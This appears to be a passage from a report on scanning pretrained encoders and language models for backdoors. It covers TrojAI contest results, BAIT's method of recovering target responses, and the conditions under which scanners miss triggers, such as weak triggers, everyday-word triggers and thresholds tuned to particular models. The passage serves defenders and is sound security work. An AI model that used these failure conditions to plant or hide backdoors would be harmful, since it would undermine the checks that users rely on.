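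Clean results look much more reliable. If 1 encoder in 100 has a backdoor and DECREE passes one as clean, the chance that it has a backdoor falls to about 1 in 11,000. For LMSanitator the chance falls to 1 in 1,100, and for AMDET on CLIP to 1 in 1,000. But these figures hold only for the kinds of backdoor included in the trials. If half of the backdoored encoders in circulation have triggers that DECREE can't find, such as faint changes to the whole image, a clean result lowers the chance only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200.

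### The TrojAI results

TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning contest, is a useful outside check because the contestants didn't build the test models. Its evaluators kept the models secret and ran the submitted scanners on computers operated by NIST, the US standards institute. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that trigger inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. They list results from 17 rounds for three teams, led by Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI International.

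Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the cross-entropy in brackets. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q over all models, where q is the probability the scanner gives to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. The organisers' target in the earlier rounds was 0.345, which a scanner would score if it always gave the correct answer a probability of 71%.

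| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.71 (6.19) | 0.88 (0.47) |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.65 (1.54) | 0.91 (0.37) |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.61 (1.35) | 0.93 (0.34) |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
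| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| Recognising names, May 2021 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
| Language tasks, summary round, January 2022 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 (0.48) |
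| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 (0.11) |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 (0.06) |
| Android apps, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 (0.29) |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 (0.65) |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 (0.32) | – | 1.00 (0.28) |

The best team's AUROC was at least 0.90 in 15 of the 17 rounds, and the same 15 rounds met the cross-entropy target. Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 in August 2020 is far worse than guessing, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues say contestants learned to avoid extreme probabilities for this reason, and the organisers later made AUROC the main measure.

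A scanner with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The TrojAI table gives no false positive rates, but we can estimate one if we assume that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.92, a threshold that catches 90% of the backdoored models would then flag about 24% of the clean ones. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, about 4% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

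These results give little direct evidence about encoders. No round listed here tested a stand-alone encoder. Most rounds used models that output labels, so a scanner could try each possible target, as Neural Cleanse does. The contestants also usually had a training set of models labelled as clean or backdoored. In some later rounds the organisers released only one clean and one backdoored model, which is closer to a defender's situation. Most teams adapted to less data, according to the final report.

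The language-model round is the most relevant to label-free scanning. Purdue's method there, BAIT, searches for the attacker's target response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty across many ordinary prompts. This works because a backdoored model has learned the target response as a fixed sequence, so each word strongly predicts the next. LMSanitator also recovers the attacker's output and leaves the trigger unknown. In the BAIT paper's test on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, while five adapted trigger searches, including DBS and the token swaps of Wallace and colleagues, averaged 0.61.

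### Costs and failure conditions

Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion is more powerful than weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running any inputs. They also say it is much more demanding, though they give no figures. It often needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning to find a meaningful pattern, which they say makes it less practical for scanning many models or for real-time use.

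Label-free scans take little compute time by comparison, at least on the small encoders in their trials. At 20 seconds each, DECREE could scan 10,000 CIFAR-10 encoders in a little over two days on one machine. At AMDET's average of 336 seconds, 10,000 CLIP text encoders would take 39 days. A user who has downloaded a single encoder could easily run either scan several times.

According to the final report, inversion can fail when triggers are large or inconsistent, when one label has several triggers, or when the trigger looks just like a pattern in ordinary data. The last condition is a problem for text, where an attacker can choose an everyday word such as "author".

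In the contest, false alarms caused by natural backdoors sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool the model) a clean model had received. A trial would not reveal an effect like this if all its clean encoders were trained the same way.

### Why the rates may not hold elsewhere

A scanner's threshold may work well only on the models used to choose it, as LMSanitator's separate settings for each architecture suggest. Wang and colleagues chose AMDET's thresholds partly by comparing results on CLIP. When they required the tokens to become alike in only 80% of the test prompts, instead of 99%, recall stayed at 97.33% but precision fell from 75.65% to 70.19%. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, AMDET would then flag about 41% of the clean ones instead of 31%.

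A scanner tuned to one set of models can do much worse on newer ones, as happened in TrojAI. The evaluators ran scanners from three successive image classification rounds on the models from all three. One team's entries for the August 2020 round did well on that round's models, but their performance carried over only a little to December's models and poorly to those from February 2021. Some of its December entries still worked on the August models, but none worked well on February's. Only its February entries did well on two rounds and reasonably on the third. All of these models did the same kind of task, so the drop could be larger on a different type of encoder.

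A scanner may even need a redesign to work on a different task. Purdue's team adapted six image classification scanners to object detection, where a model finds and labels several objects in a picture. The adapted scanners averaged 0.61 in detection accuracy, while the team's own scanner, built for object detection, averaged 0.94. The team ran the comparison itself, but the gap is large.

Evaluations are also weaker when their clean models share a parent. The TrojAI organisers trained models from scratch where they could, because models fine-tuned from one original tend to have similar weights. They say fine-tuning makes detection significantly easier, since a scanner can compare a model with its original and look for odd behaviour in the difference. This matters most for weight analysis, but AMDET's search and the search on retrievers also compare the suspect with a reference model. Clean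 models with a shared parent also provide fewer independent tests of the false positive rate, as with AMDET's clean encoders.

LMSanitator's 480 clean results may not come from 480 different models. Wei and colleagues made 120 clean models for each architecture and picked 30 at random for each of four attacks. If they drew each set of 30 from the full 120, they would have tested about 82 different models per architecture, or roughly 330 across the four architectures.

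The trials of DECREE and LMSanitator also left out attacks that had partly failed, although a weak backdoor can still do damage and may be harder to find. The TrojAI evaluators had excluded some models from two rounds because their backdoors were too weak. In a question answering round, most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of attack success, while the official backdoored models scored at least 0.75. The evaluators ran every scanner submitted up to March 2024 on the excluded models, and the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05.

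The results for large language models were much less reassuring. Four teams' best scanners had an AUROC of 1.00 on the official models, where every trigger worked at least 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the same four scanners' results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and neither experiment was limited to trigger inversion.

### What to do after a flag

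A flag from any of these scanners is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of an attack. Even a 13% chance of a backdoor may justify switching to another encoder if the user can do so easily. Accusing the uploader would require much stronger evidence.

Repeating the same scan can add less evidence than it seems to, because if a clean model has a natural backdoor, a second search will probably find it again. If LMSanitator flagged a model twice and the two errors were independent, the chance of a backdoor would rise from 13% to about 70%, but the real rise is probably smaller. A second scan is better evidence if it differs from the first, for example by using another shadow dataset or a different kind of search. In TrojAI, combinations of scanners from several teams did better than combinations from one team, although their results on a further set of unseen models varied.

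Comparing the suspect encoder with a clean reference model deals with natural backdoors more directly. The defender runs the same search on the original encoder, or on other clean encoders of the same family, and checks whether the suspect's score stands out. They can also apply the recovered patch or vector to the reference. If it collapses the reference's embeddings too, the weakness probably came from the shared parent. The weakness is still a risk if an attacker could produce the same change in a real input, and it could be a planted backdoor if the parent came from an untrusted source.

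The defender can then apply the recovered change to new inputs and see where their embeddings go. For a text encoder, the defender can also look for real words that have the same effect as a soft trigger. If a short, ordinary phrase reliably sends unrelated texts to one target in the suspect encoder but not in the reference encoder, that is much stronger evidence of a planted backdoor than the flag alone.

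### What to do after a clean result

If a scan finds no backdoor, the defender can reasonably use the encoder where a missed backdoor would do limited harm. Where the stakes are higher, the defender should first search again from new starting points, because the first search may have stalled. On RoBERTa-large, LMSanitator missed 27 of 120 backdoored models, or 22.5%. If these misses were due to unlucky starting points, a second full set of restarts would cut the miss rate to about 5%. The second set would also raise the share of clean models flagged from 6.7% to as much as 13%, giving the defender more flags to check.

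More restarts don't help if the search objective doesn't fit the trigger. A defender who worries about a trigger that changes from image to image, or one that scatters embeddings, needs a different objective or a check on each incoming input. They should also record which encoder file they scanned, the settings they used, and the kinds of trigger they were looking for, and scan again after anyone else fine-tunes the encoder.
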